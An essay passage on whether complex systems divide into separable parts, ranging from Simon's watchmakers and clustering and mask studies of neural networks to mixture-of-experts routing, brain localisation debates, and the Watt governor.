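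If the chance of an interruption is 1 in 100 for each part added, Simon calculates that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. The calculation is wrong. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, notes written for a computer engineering course at MIT, credits Nancy Lynch with noticing the problem and gives a corrected version based on an analysis by Tom Leighton. With a chance p of interruption at each part, the expected number of steps needed to complete an assembly of k parts comes to

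S = [1/(1 − p)ᵏ − 1] / p

For k = 10 this is about 10.6 steps, and Hora has to make 111 such assemblies, which takes about 1,174 steps. For k = 1,000 it is about 2.3 million steps, so Hora is about 1,973 times as fast as Tempus. Simon multiplied three ratios, one of which compared the work lost per interruption when it should have been per assembly. The mistake changes the answer by only a factor of two, so his argument still holds.

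Its biological assumptions are more doubtful. In a related argument about the mind, the philosopher Peter Carruthers claims that complex organisms can evolve only if selection can change their components independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) gives the objection that many traits don't change independently. Having two lungs, for example, depends on the same developmental mechanisms that make the rest of the body symmetrical.

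Training a neural network doesn't require stable subassemblies in the way that Tempus did, because nothing falls to pieces between steps. At each step, gradient descent, the usual training method, calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the network's error, then shifts all the weights slightly in the directions that reduce it.

Simon offers a second example that fits training better. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, and a burglar working blindly would have to try about fifty billion billion combinations. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, about 500 tries are enough. Simon says that such signs of progress do for problem solving what stable subassemblies do for evolution. A gradient is also a sign of progress, but it shows only which way to move a weight given the current values of all the others, whereas a click identifies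 the correct setting of one dial regardless of the other dials. Gradient descent can therefore improve a network in which everything depends on everything else, so the argument from speed of assembly gives little reason to expect a trained network to have separable parts.

There might be other reasons. Biologists have suggested that organisms become modular because connections use resources, but ordinary training does not penalize connections. The closest thing in training to a ringing telephone is probably dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. Researchers have to measure whether networks end up with separable parts.

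### One system, several divisions

Even a system that divides cleanly may divide differently depending on how it is described. In the early 1970s, the philosopher William Wimsatt compared a piece of granite with a fruit fly. Dividing the granite by chemical composition, density or electrical conductivity gives much the same boundaries, but dividing the fly by organs, cell types, developmental fields or physiological systems gives boundaries that cross one another. Saltzer's notes give the example of a book, which divides into pages and lines but also into chapters and paragraphs. These divisions coincide only occasionally, as when a chapter starts on a new page.

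Boundaries that cross are a problem only when the causes at work run between descriptions. Wimsatt called such a system interactionally complex. If its variables are grouped by how strongly they interact, as in tests of near-decomposability, a single group will contain variables from several descriptions, such as anatomy and biochemistry. Even a careful specialist who uses only one of those descriptions will leave out strong causes.

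An investigator can likewise divide a neural network by layer, by strength of connection, by the information its activations carry, or by which tasks fail when a part is removed. These divisions need not match, which matters when researchers report that a network is or isn't modular.

### Sealed modules and specialised modules

Psychologists argued for decades about whether the mind has modules, partly because they meant different things by the word. Fodor's 1983 book lists nine typical features of a module, including speed, automatic operation, a narrow subject matter and a fixed place in the brain. The most important is encapsulation, which means that the module can use only its inputs and its own store of information while it works. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to people who have just measured them. The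 system that judges length seems unable to use what those people know.

In the McGurk effect, what people see changes what they hear. This is not a clear counterexample, because one sealed system for speech could take input from both eyes and ears, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. It is harder to explain in this way why people shown one flash with two beeps report two flashes.

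Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in Cognition*, define modules by functional specialisation instead. On their view, a module is a mechanism that evolved to do a particular job and accepts only information in a form it can process. It may still have access to a great deal of information from elsewhere, just as a company's legal department is specialised even if its lawyers can read every other department's files. Barrett and Kurzban complain that critics often conclude a system isn't modular because it lacks one of Fodor's features, which shows only that it isn't modular in Fodor's sense.

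That complaint is fair, but a module that meets only the looser definition may be harder to study. A sealed module can be studied more or less alone. If a specialised module draws on information from across the system, understanding it may require studying the whole system. Barrett and Kurzban themselves say that asking whether a system "is or is not" modular isn't useful, and that researchers should ask what it computes. An attention head in a transformer could easily be specialised, but it reads from the shared residual stream, so it isn't sealed.

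### Clusters in a network's weights

Some researchers have looked for modules by treating a network as a graph and checking whether its neurons fall into strongly connected groups. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022), which uses a standard score from graph theory, cautions that modularity in this sense differs from what engineers mean by the word. A group of strongly connected neurons need not have an identifiable function.

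Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, ignored the signs of the weights and used their sizes as the strengths of the connections. An algorithm then divided the neurons into twelve groups, and they scored the result by the normalised cut:

n-cut = the sum, over all groups, of (connection weight leaving the group ÷ total connection weight of the group's neurons)

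Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives roughly the share of connection weight that runs between groups. For comparison, they shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps their values but destroys their arrangement. The table converts some of their scores into shares.

| Network | Share crossing, trained | Share crossing, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, ordinary training | 84% | 85% |
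| Handwritten digits, pruned | 74% | 77% |
| Handwritten digits, pruned and trained with dropout | 70% | 77% |
| VGG-16, photographs | 65% | 68% |
| ResNet-50, photographs | 34% | 35% |
| Inception-V3, photographs | 24% | 24% |

Pruning here means deleting connections during further training until only a tenth are left. Every network in the table is more clustered than nearly all its shuffled versions, so the effect is statistically reliable but often tiny. Inception-V3 has few connections between clusters mainly because engineers built it with parallel branches, and its shuffled versions are almost as clustered.

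In all of these networks, a far larger share of the connection strength crosses between groups than in the two rooms with e = 0.01, where only 2 per cent crosses the boundary. At e = 0.5, where the rooms no longer act as units, the share is 50 per cent. The comparison is rough because more of the weight is bound to cross when there are twelve groups. If all connections were equally strong, about 92 per cent would cross between twelve equal groups. Still, a network with 70 per cent of its connection weight running between groups does not count as nearly decomposable into those groups. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier paper that used the same method, calls its trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

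Where networks are clustered, the clustering does seem to come from learning. Filan and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 images of random dots with random labels, which the networks could not memorise, and the pruned networks were no more clustered than their shuffled versions. With only 3,000 such images, networks trained without dropout memorised all the labels, and all ten were more clustered than every shuffled version. The task also mattered. Networks that had to add two digits shown side by side became more clustered, relative to their shuffled versions, than networks that only had to name a digit shown twice. But training on a mixture of two unrelated datasets didn't produce more clustering than training on either alone, though it should have if each type of input got its own region of the network. Small convolutional networks, which scan an image with reusable filters, were mostly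 no more clustered than their shuffled versions.

### Finding a module by what it does

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, object that neurons often only carry signals for several computations, while the weights perform those computations. They therefore looked for modules among the weights. They trained a network, froze its weights, and trained a mask that keeps or deletes each weight, with a penalty for keeping too many, until the remaining weights could do one subtask. If the mask has found the module for that subtask, deleting only the weights it kept should impair that subtask but not the others.

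They first trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs. The networks showed some specialisation, since the masks for the two operations overlapped less in the middle layers than near the input and output, and multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

The second test gave a network four numbers, a, b, c and d, and asked for a + b and c + d at separate outputs. An engineer would build one adder and use it twice. For an LSTM, a type of network that processes its input over several steps, the results were:

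| Weights kept | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those in the mask for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All except those in the mask for a + b | 2% | 100% |

The network had learned addition twice, in two separate places. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reusing one adder is difficult because the same weights would have to carry numbers to the adder as well as add them. The network therefore has no single addition module, even though each of its two adders is cleanly separable.

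Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, asked whether networks also split a single judgement into separate checks. In one task, a network was given four pictures, each of a pair of shapes, and had to pick the odd one out. In three of them, one shape was inside the other and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. The network might check "inside" and "touching" separately, or it might only have learned to recognise the combination. For each check, they trained a mask to select the weights responsible, then deleted those weights. If the checks are separate, deleting the "inside" weights should reduce accuracy more on cases that depend on "inside" than on cases that depend on "touching". They ran the same test for rules of grammar in BERT-Small, a small language model.

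The results mostly fit what we would expect if the models used separate checks, though some fit better than others. In ResNet-50 models trained on number and contact, the contact check seemed to use a small, separable set of weights, while the number check was spread out. Pretraining made the language models more consistently modular, but not the vision models.

Because the mask is itself trained, this method may create a module that the network never used. Lepori and colleagues checked for this by running the procedure on networks with random weights. Three of their sets of results, including the one for the number check, did not differ significantly from those of the random networks, but the others did. This control makes the positive results considerably more convincing. However, the method can only find subtasks that the researcher has thought of in advance, and a network may divide the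 task in some other way.

### Experts that nobody assigned

Mixture-of-experts models are divided into parts by design. In many large language models, each layer has several sets of neurons, called experts, and a small component called a router that sends each token to a few of them. Engineers use this design mainly to save computation, and they don't choose what each expert specialises in.

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model don't necessarily specialise by subject. In 2024, Albert Jiang and colleagues at Mistral AI described Mixtral, which has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. They found no obvious division by topic, and papers in physics, biology and philosophy went to much the same experts. The choice of expert was more clearly related to the form of the text. The word "self" in Python code often went to the same expert, and neighbouring tokens shared an expert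 more often than expected by chance. Later that year, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found clearer specialisation by subject in OLMoE, which has 64 experts per layer and uses eight for each token.

Some models may lack topic experts partly because of how they were trained, so their absence doesn't show that language can't be divided by topic. Engineers add a penalty that makes the router spread tokens evenly, so that every expert gets used. In *Demons in the Detail* (2025), Zihan Qiu and colleagues at Alibaba pointed out that most software applies this penalty to very small batches of text. If a batch contains only computer code, the router has to spread the code over all the experts, and none can specialise in it. When Qiu's team balanced the load over a much larger batch, the experts specialised more by subject and the models performed better.

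An expert takes its input from the residual stream, whatever it specialises in. It has a definite boundary, but what it computes may still depend heavily on the rest of the model.

### Building networks that come apart

If ordinary training doesn't produce separable parts, researchers can try to encourage them. Filan and colleagues tried two methods. In the one that needed less computation, they gave each neuron one of ten random tags, multiplied the weights of connections between different tags by 0.6 and within a tag by 4.6, and then trained as usual. In pruned networks that read handwritten digits, this reduced the share of connection weight crossing between groups from 74 per cent to 48 per cent, and accuracy was 98.3 per cent instead of 98.4. The method had little effect on convolutional networks.

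Their other method penalised the network throughout training for being hard to divide. In small pruned networks, this reduced the crossing share from about 59 to 46 per cent, but accuracy also fell from 93.4 to 89.6 per cent. Satvik Golechha and colleagues took up the idea in *Modular Training of Neural Networks Aids Interpretability* (2025). They found that the clusters in existing models were heavily entangled, and used their own penalty to train image classifiers and small language models whose clusters interact less. These methods make a network easier to divide, but they don't determine what each cluster will do.

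In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make a network's individual paths readable by training it with very few connections. This changes the network itself, whereas sparse autoencoders rewrite the activations of a finished one. The researchers trained small transformers on Python code, forcing most weights to be zero and leaving as few as about one in a thousand nonzero. They then looked for the smallest set of components that could still do a simple task, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In one model, one neuron responds to quotation marks in general, another distinguishes double from single, and an attention head carries this distinction to the end of the string. The circuits were about sixteen times smaller than those in ordinary dense transformers of similar ability.

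Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of the same ability. For a model of a given size, more sparsity makes the circuits simpler and the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a very small number for a language model. Their work shows that a transformer can do certain tasks in a few separable steps. It is weaker evidence that a dense model does the same tasks in the same steps, because sparsity kept the sparse model from doing them any other way.

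Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, would put the constraint in the hardware. Modern chips move data between distant components so cheaply that designers have no reason to keep a computation local. They propose machines with slower communication and more capable individual nodes, and they argue by analogy with simpler statistical models. In an additive model,

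y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

each input makes its own contribution, and anyone can study f₁ without knowing the rest. Most real problems also need terms such as g(x₁, x₂), which depend on two inputs together, and each such term makes the model more accurate and harder to take apart. Seet and colleagues expect localised machines to remain competitive on smaller datasets, and think that companies would adopt them only if they also saved energy. They cite an earlier method, brain-inspired modular training, which charges a network for long connections and reportedly loses only a little performance, though only on small tasks.

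Their example of a working localised machine is the brain, where signals travel slowly and communication uses a lot of resources. They concede that the brain is hard to call interpretable, and think this is mainly because the functions that biological neurons compute match poorly with the ones people use in mathematics. If they are right, keeping interactions local would make a system's parts easier to find, but somebody would still have to work out what each part does.

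## Assigning functions to parts of the brain

Neuroscientists began assigning functions to parts of the brain long before they could measure how strongly those parts affect one another. They had to assume that the brain divides into parts with separate jobs, and see how much progress they could make on that basis. William Bechtel and Robert Richardson defend this approach in the first two chapters of *Discovering Complexity* (1993), beginning with "Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery", though they don't claim that the assumption is usually true.

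### An assumption to start from

According to Bechtel and Richardson, decomposition assumes that a system's behaviour comes from a small number of simpler functions that hardly interact, and localisation assumes that particular components perform those functions. They call both steps heuristics, or rules of thumb that shorten a search by excluding most possibilities in advance. Chess players need such rules because a game with 30 legal moves at each of 60 turns can go in about 10⁸⁸ ways. A heuristic fails systematically, in cases where the assumption behind it is false.

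An example from genetics shows how much work the assumption saves. Suppose a population has two versions of each of ten genes. If the genes vary independently, a biologist can describe the population with ten numbers, one frequency for each gene. If certain versions tend to occur together, the biologist needs the frequency of each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which takes 1,023 numbers (the last frequency follows from the others). A neuroscientist who tried to allow for every interaction from the start would have the same problem with far more parts.

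The simplest localisation makes one part responsible for a whole ability, as when anatomists assigned vision to the back of the brain. Bechtel and Richardson say that the first models of a system often take this form but seldom survive. They think researchers can learn more when such a model fails than when it succeeds, because the failure points to influences the model left out.

Researchers may respond by keeping the same parts but assigning them different functions. *Mechanistic decomposition and reduction in complex, context-sensitive systems* (2022), by the philosopher Daniel Burnston, describes an experiment in which mice received one stimulus and, after a delay, another. They had to lick to the left if the two matched and to the right if they did not. One hypothesis was that frontal areas compare the stimuli and a motor area called the ALM only turns the result into a lick. If so,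 disabling the ALM before the second stimulus should not affect performance. But the mice did worse, and the longer the researchers disabled the ALM, the worse the mice did. Disabling the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal area, affected performance only when done during the first stimulus. Without the ALM, mice could still link a single stimulus to a lick. The results suggest that the ALM makes the comparison and that the frontal areas supply it with information about the first stimulus.

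At other times researchers keep the functions and divide the brain into different parts. Neuroscientists commonly treat the visual area V4, which responds to both colour and form, as two sections with one job each. Bechtel and Richardson also allow for systems in which neither change works, because the organisation of the whole system determines what each part does. They call these systems integrated. Early twentieth-century biochemists treated metabolism as a chain of separate reactions, until work on coenzymes showed that this was a serious oversimplification.

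### Learning from damage

Neuroscientists have learned a great deal from brains that work badly, because it is hard to see what each part contributes when the whole system works smoothly. The psychologist Richard Gregory warned in the 1960s that such evidence is easy to misinterpret. If removing a resistor makes a radio hum, it does not follow that the resistor's function was to suppress hum. Bechtel and Richardson point out that stimulating a part carries the same risk, because the resulting effect need not be the part's normal function.

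Neuropsychologists, who study the mental effects of brain damage, try to reduce the risk by comparing tasks. In a single dissociation, a patient does badly on one task and normally on another. After surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes in 1953, the patient H.M. could still repeat a short list of digits, but he formed almost no lasting memories of new events. This could mean that short-term and long-term memory have separate stores, or that forming lasting memories is harder, so any damage would affect it first.

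A double dissociation adds a second patient with the opposite pattern. In 1969, Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described K.F., who could repeat only about two digits but had normal long-term memory. Difficulty alone can't explain both patients. If both tasks drew on one resource, and one needed 60 units of it and the other 40, a patient with 50 units left would fail the first task and pass the second, but no patient could pass the first and fail the second. The tasks must therefore differ in more than how much of a single resource they need. These cases don't show what the other difference is, and it need not match the names psychologists give the tasks.

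The inference also depends on the assumption that undamaged components go on working as they did before the damage. In *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, Martha Farah (1994) called this the locality assumption and used computer simulations to argue that it is often false. If it is false, the patient's remaining abilities don't show what the surviving components used to do.

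One of them was a network that she had built with James McClelland in 1991 to explain a puzzling pair of disorders. Some patients lose much of their knowledge of animals and plants but still know about tools and furniture, and a few show the reverse. This looks like a double dissociation between a store for living things and a store for everything else. The network had no such stores. It had 60 units for how things look and 20 for what they do or are used for. Farah and McClelland had asked people to mark both sorts of description in dictionary definitions, and set the balance accordingly:

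| | Units for appearance, on average | Units for use, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Living thing | 16.1 | 2.1 |
| Non-living thing | 9.4 | 6.7 |

They trained the network to link each thing's name, picture and description, then removed units. Removing appearance units harmed knowledge of living things more than knowledge of non-living things, and removing use units had the opposite effect. The network therefore reproduced the double dissociation, although no part of it was devoted to either category.

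Removing appearance units also made the network worse at retrieving the behaviour and uses of living things, even though every use unit was intact. During training, the use units came to depend on signals from the appearance units. Losing those signals had a serious effect for living things because each had only about two use units and many appearance units. Someone who relied on the locality assumption would wrongly have concluded that the use units were damaged too.

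In *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?*, Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997) asked in what sense her models violate the assumption. The answer seems to depend on how one describes the parts. Each surviving unit still follows the same rule with the same weights, and only its inputs have changed. But if the use units' function is to supply facts about what things do, they no longer perform it properly. So locality can hold for single units but fail for the larger parts in a psychologist's diagram.

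Farah's critics mostly accepted the problem but disagreed about what to do next. *Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994), a commentary on her article, argued that researchers could give up the locality assumption without accepting that knowledge is spread over many units, and that many neuropsychologists had already done so. Crusio (1997), in *Neuropsychological inference using a microphrenological approach does not need a locality assumption*, found her case convincing but objected that she offered no research strategy to replace the old one. He suggested studying natural differences between individuals in anatomy and behaviour, with the help of genetics. Farah's simulations suggest another method, building a model of the intact system, damaging it, and comparing the results with data from patients. The comparison remains uncertain because a brain may reorganise during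 recovery and its surviving parts may take over some of the lost functions, as surviving parts of language models can after ablation.

### Perception and cognition

Many psychologists treat perception as one large part of the mind and cognition, which includes beliefs, desires and plans, as another. *Précis of "Cognition does not affect perception"* (Firestone, 2019) describes this distinction as deeply ingrained in the field. Hundreds of experiments seemed to show that what people believe or want changes what they see, which would blur the distinction. *Cognition does not affect perception* (Firestone and Scholl, 2016) argues that none of them provides convincing evidence of this.

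One of these experiments reported that people who had just recalled an unethical act rated a room as darker. Firestone and Scholl repeated it, but asked people to match the room to one of several grey patches instead of giving a number. If guilt made everything look darker, it would darken the patches too, and the effect should cancel out. The effect remained, so it probably came from how people made or reported their judgements. Firestone and Scholl named the mistake of overlooking this cancellation after El Greco, whose elongated figures some people have blamed on a defect of his eyesight. Such a defect would have stretched his view of the canvas as well as the model, so the distortions would have cancelled out.

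Beck and Clevenger, who called this approach the "folly of boxology", praised Firestone and Scholl for exposing such errors but objected to the conclusion that vision is isolated from the rest of the mind. They thought the question arises only if one already pictures the mind as a series of separate stages. In one study they cite, recognising an image changed activity in early visual cortex. In another, attention changed responses in the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eye and the cortex.

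Such studies are good evidence against the view that visual processing runs only one way, from the eye to belief, but weaker evidence against Firestone and Scholl. They accept that attention affects what people see, but compare it to moving the eyes, which changes the input to vision. Signals running back into visual areas could have many effects without making a guilty person see a darker room. To answer Firestone and Scholl, a critic needs to show an effect on visual experience that survives tests like the one with the grey patches.

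Ogilvie and Carruthers (2016), in *Firestone & Scholl conflate two distinct issues*, argued instead that perception and cognition can remain fully distinct even if cognition affects perception, because identifying the visual system is a separate task from showing that it is sealed off. Barrett and Kurzban's specialised but open legal department illustrated the same idea. If Ogilvie and Carruthers are right, evidence of outside influence isn't enough to rule out perception as a distinct part of the mind. Defenders of the distinction still have to explain what the visual system does that other systems don't, since they can no longer identify it by its isolation.

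### Regions with more than one job

A more basic difficulty is that one region may contribute to many tasks. Michael Anderson reviewed brain-imaging studies in 2010 and found that the average area of cortex was involved in at least nine types of task. He called this neural reuse. In *Getting over Atomism*, Burnston notes that the number depends on how one sorts tasks into types, but that regions still look versatile when tasks are sorted differently.

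A region can be reused and still have only one function. On an assembly line, a machine that bends tubes helps to make both frames and handlebars, yet it has one job. Anderson himself proposed in 2010 that each local circuit does one fairly simple thing for all the larger systems it belongs to. Alternatively, a region may contain several small groups of neurons with different jobs, mixed so finely that a scan shows one active area.

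Burnston's best example against both suggestions is the middle temporal area, or MT. Neuroscientists long described it as the part of the visual cortex that represents motion, but its neurons also respond to depth. Their activity predicts a monkey's judgements of depth, and researchers can alter those judgements by stimulating the area. About 94 per cent of the neurons respond selectively to both motion and depth, so researchers can't divide them into a motion group and a depth group. The two kinds of selectivity are also statistically independent, and MT can represent depth when nothing is moving. Anyone who insists on one function per region needs a description that covers everything MT does but excludes the rest of the visual cortex. "Processing visual information" might cover both motion and depth, but it would apply equally well to the neighbouring areas.

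### Fear extinction

Luiz Pessoa's objection goes further, because he doubts that every region has a function of its own. He thinks neuroscientists could not work out some mental processes from the functions of the individual regions that together carry them out. On the ordinary view, which he describes in *Emergence in the brain, Part I*, a post based on his book *The Entangled Brain* (2022), the brain is nearly decomposable, so they could work out any mental process this way, perhaps with some difficulty.

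Pessoa's example is fear extinction. A rat that is repeatedly shocked after seeing a light learns to fear the light, and if the light then keeps appearing without the shock, the fear fades. *Not Every Thing Must Go*, a reply to Pessoa by Boone, Van Rooy and De Brigard, retells how neuroscientists came to explain this. They already regarded the amygdala as central to learning fear, so they looked for something that could inhibit it, and in the 1990s they found evidence that the medial prefrontal cortex does. In the resulting diagram, the thalamus relays visual information about the light, the hippocampus adds information about the surroundings, the amygdala produces the fear, and the prefrontal cortex suppresses it.

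Pessoa objects that many more regions take part, and that the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex each send signals to the other. Neither comes first in any simple sense, so the diagram can't show one as the source of the emotion and the other as its controller. The function may belong to their joint activity. In *Emergence in the brain, Part II*, Pessoa calls networks "Type II networks" when their regions have no well-defined functions alone. He cites a study in which monkeys had to remember where to look during a delay. One frontal and one parietal area stayed active throughout the delay, and their activity was so closely linked on each trial that the researchers suggested treating the two areas as a "single functional unit".

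A toy calculation shows how much this example can prove. Suppose two regions each pass on 99 per cent of the activity they receive, and each sends its output to the other. Once the stimulus has gone, ten trips round the loop leave

0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%

of the activity. If a surgeon cuts either connection, the activity disappears almost at once. Neither region has half of the memory. Yet each has a job that researchers could measure separately, and the two jobs together explain why the activity lasts. A memory that belongs to the loop is therefore compatible with parts that have functions. For Pessoa's stronger claim to be true, the contribution of each region would have to depend on the other in such a way that no separate statement of it was possible.

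Pessoa says a sceptic could always reply that brain regions do have definite functions and neuroscientists just haven't found the right ones yet. He predicts that the search for them will fail in many cases, because there is no catalogue of basic functions from which all the others follow. Neither side can currently show that it is right. Pessoa admits that strong evidence for such collective activity in the brain is still limited, partly because it is hard to record from many regions at once.

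### A feedback loop that researchers did take apart

Boone and colleagues answer with a feedback loop that researchers understand much better. When the body cools, receptors send signals to the preoptic area of the hypothalamus. The preoptic area then stops inhibiting a pathway to the spinal cord, and the muscles start to shiver. Shivering produces heat, which changes the signals from the receptors, and once the body is warm enough, the preoptic area inhibits the pathway again. Other pathways from the preoptic area narrow the blood vessels and burn brown fat, and still others cause sweating when the body is too hot.

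The parts of the system that keeps the body warm affect one another in a loop, as the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex do. Physiologists nevertheless worked out what each part does by repeatedly dividing the system into smaller parts. Pessoa could reply that keeping warm is automatic and may tell us little about cognition. Boone and colleagues doubt that evolution would have given the nervous system entirely different principles for thinking, and they question whether there is a sharp line between automatic and cognitive processes.

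Their example shows that feedback alone doesn't prevent decomposition. It is probably an easier case than fear extinction, though, because the loop runs through body temperature, which researchers can measure and hold steady while they observe the preoptic area. Nobody has an equally simple way to measure and control the signals between the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex.

Boone and colleagues also object to Pessoa's use of prediction because, as Cummins argued, people can often explain what they could not have predicted. Even if nobody could have predicted fear extinction by studying single regions, the functions of those regions might still explain it. This is a fair objection to the test in Pessoa's first post, but it doesn't affect the claim in his second that some regions have no functions of their own.

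In their reply, Boone and colleagues concede Pessoa's point that neural functions need not relate directly to behaviour or have a simple psychological name. The functions that physiologists found in the temperature system are very local, such as one group of neurons releasing another from inhibition, and none of them is "keeping warm". Boone and colleagues expect the same for fear, and cite midbrain neurons that use dopamine to suppress certain inhibitory signals in the amygdala during extinction. They regard it as an open question whether anyone will find concepts that connect these small functions to something like fear.

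They resist Pessoa's further proposal to replace categories such as emotion, memory and attention with complex behaviours that evolution shaped. They warn that scientists who drop the old categories may lose track of what they wanted to explain. They add that he has not said how natural selection could have produced the networks to which he assigns these behaviours.

### Functions that change with context

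Burnston concedes even more to Pessoa's side but argues that decomposition is still viable. He distinguishes two views that critics tend to treat as one. Atomism is the view that researchers can state a part's function with little reference to the surrounding system, and that they should explain the whole by combining these fixed functions. Contextualism is the view that a part's function may change with its circumstances. Contextualism requires only that researchers can say what a part does within a given context, and that different parts change their functions in different ways. For example, MT and V4 may each do several things, as long as they don't do the same things in the same circumstances.

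He thinks that critics who reject decomposition because brain regions are versatile and constantly affect one another are refuting atomism, which he agrees is false of complex systems. To show that some form of decomposition survives without atomism, he describes how one region can carry different signals. Large groups of neurons produce electrical rhythms, and a single neuron's firing may be tied to a particular rhythm. A neuron might fire equally often for a light and a dark stimulus, so its rate alone doesn't distinguish them. But if its firing is tied to a slow rhythm for the dark stimulus and a faster one for the light one, other neurons could separate the signals, much as a radio separates two stations. Neuroscientists call this multiplexing.

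Burnston gives the posterior parietal cortex as an example of a region that does this. In one experiment, people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and, after a delay, pressed a button. During the delay, the parietal and prefrontal cortex became more synchronised at 12 to 30 cycles per second. The strength of the synchrony predicted whether people would answer correctly, but not which answer they would give. This fits the hypothesis that these areas keep the evidence available until the person responds. When a task also requires attention to a particular place, the parietal cortex synchronises with a partly different set of areas, at 30 cycles per second or more.

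The frequency at which brain regions synchronise may differ even between closely related tasks. In another experiment, people drove a virtual friend between shops and then answered questions about the trip. The same regions of the temporal, parietal and frontal lobes synchronised at 1 to 4 cycles per second when they recalled which shops were close together, and at 7 to 10 cycles per second when they recalled the order of the visits.

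Burnston admits that most of these studies only report correlations, so the rhythms might accompany the change of function without helping to cause it. He does cite a few interventions. In one, researchers used weak currents to push the frontal and parietal rhythms out of step, and people got worse at choosing between options of different value. This is evidence that the timing matters, but not that each frequency has the particular job the theory assigns to it.

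Burnston's later paper argues that neuroscientists can often find the mechanism that changes the context, and uses fear extinction as one example. A rat may lose its fear of a light in one cage and keep it in another. The amygdala responds to a shock with or without a preceding cue, whereas the hippocampus responds when a cue comes first. Damage to the hippocampus disrupts extinction that depends on the place. Burnston therefore assigns the hippocampus the function of registering the context and controlling whether the amygdala's fear memory takes effect. This gives the two regions different functions, but it doesn't explain the two-way interaction between the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex, which was the part of the case that Pessoa stressed.

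If contextualism is right, researchers who know what a brain region does in one task can't assume it does the same in another, and they can't learn its function by studying that region alone. Burnston accepts these limits and says researchers must discover how far each finding extends.

### Could contextualism turn out to be false?

If a brain region's function may change with context, someone defending the assignment of functions to regions could explain away any surprising result by claiming that the context was new. If every observation had its own context, the theory would just be a list of the data. Michael Silberstein, who thinks that systems like the brain need a different kind of explanation, complains that mechanists who allow for context in this way are describing his own view in other words.

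Burnston answers that researchers have to separate the changes that alter a region's function from those that don't. An experiment on MT by Marlene Cohen and William Newsome shows how they can do this in advance. One neuron might respond most to motion up and to the left, and another to motion up and to the right. If a monkey has to choose between up and down, firing in either neuron supports "up". If it has to choose between left and right, they support opposite answers. If the brain regroups its neurons to suit the task, random variations in the two neurons' firing should be more strongly correlated in the first task than in the second. Cohen and Newsome found this pattern. The correlation could easily have been the same in both tasks, which would have counted against regrouping. They defined the contexts by the monkey's instructions, not by the neural data the contexts were meant to explain.

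Contextualism would be false of a system if its parts had no stable function even after researchers had fixed the task, or if all the parts changed in the same way. It would also be false if a part's function depended on an endless chain of earlier influences, so that no context ever ended. Burnston takes this last possibility seriously and says that only evidence can settle it. His suggestions about where a context might end, such as brief periods when a rhythm weakens and the neurons become ready for a new task, are still tentative. Contextualism is much harder to refute as a general policy of looking for functions within contexts, because failing to find such functions doesn't prove that there are none.

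## Explaining a system without dividing it into parts

Burnston thinks a part's function can change with context, but he still expects each part to have a function. Some philosophers and modellers think we can understand certain systems better without assigning functions to parts. They instead describe how the whole system changes over time, or the overall pattern of its connections. Their best-known example is a device for controlling steam engines.

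### Two ways to govern an engine

The owner of an eighteenth-century cotton mill wanted the engine to turn at a steady speed, although the boiler pressure varied and so did the number of machines at work. Letting in more steam through a valve speeds an engine up, so someone or something had to keep adjusting the valve. In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder compared two solutions. Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, gives the steps of the one a programmer might think of, from an earlier version of van Gelder's argument:

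1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they differ, measure the steam pressure, calculate the change needed, and adjust the valve.
4. Go back to step 1.

Separate devices would measure, calculate and adjust, and another would keep the steps in order. This solution is easy to draw as boxes and arrows.

The governor usually credited to James Watt doesn't work in steps. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a metal ball. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage from the arms closes the valve a little. When it slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens. If θ is the angle between the arms and the spindle, and ω is the speed of the engine, then

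d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

The left side is the acceleration of the arm angle. The first term on the right is the outward effect of the rotation, where the constant n converts engine speed into spindle speed. The second is the effect of gravity, which pulls the arms down (g is the strength of gravity and l is the length of the arms). The last is friction in the hinges, which stops the arms from swinging forever.

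Philosophers have usually discussed only this equation, as Weinberger (2025) points out in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*. He adds one for the engine:

I dω/dt = P₁ − P

P₁ is the turning force from the steam, P is the opposing force of the load, and I measures how hard it is to change the speed of the rotating parts. The arm angle sets the valve and therefore P₁. At every moment, the engine's speed affects how the arm angle is changing, and the arm angle affects how the speed is changing. Two systems related in this way are called coupled.

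### Does the governor have functional parts?

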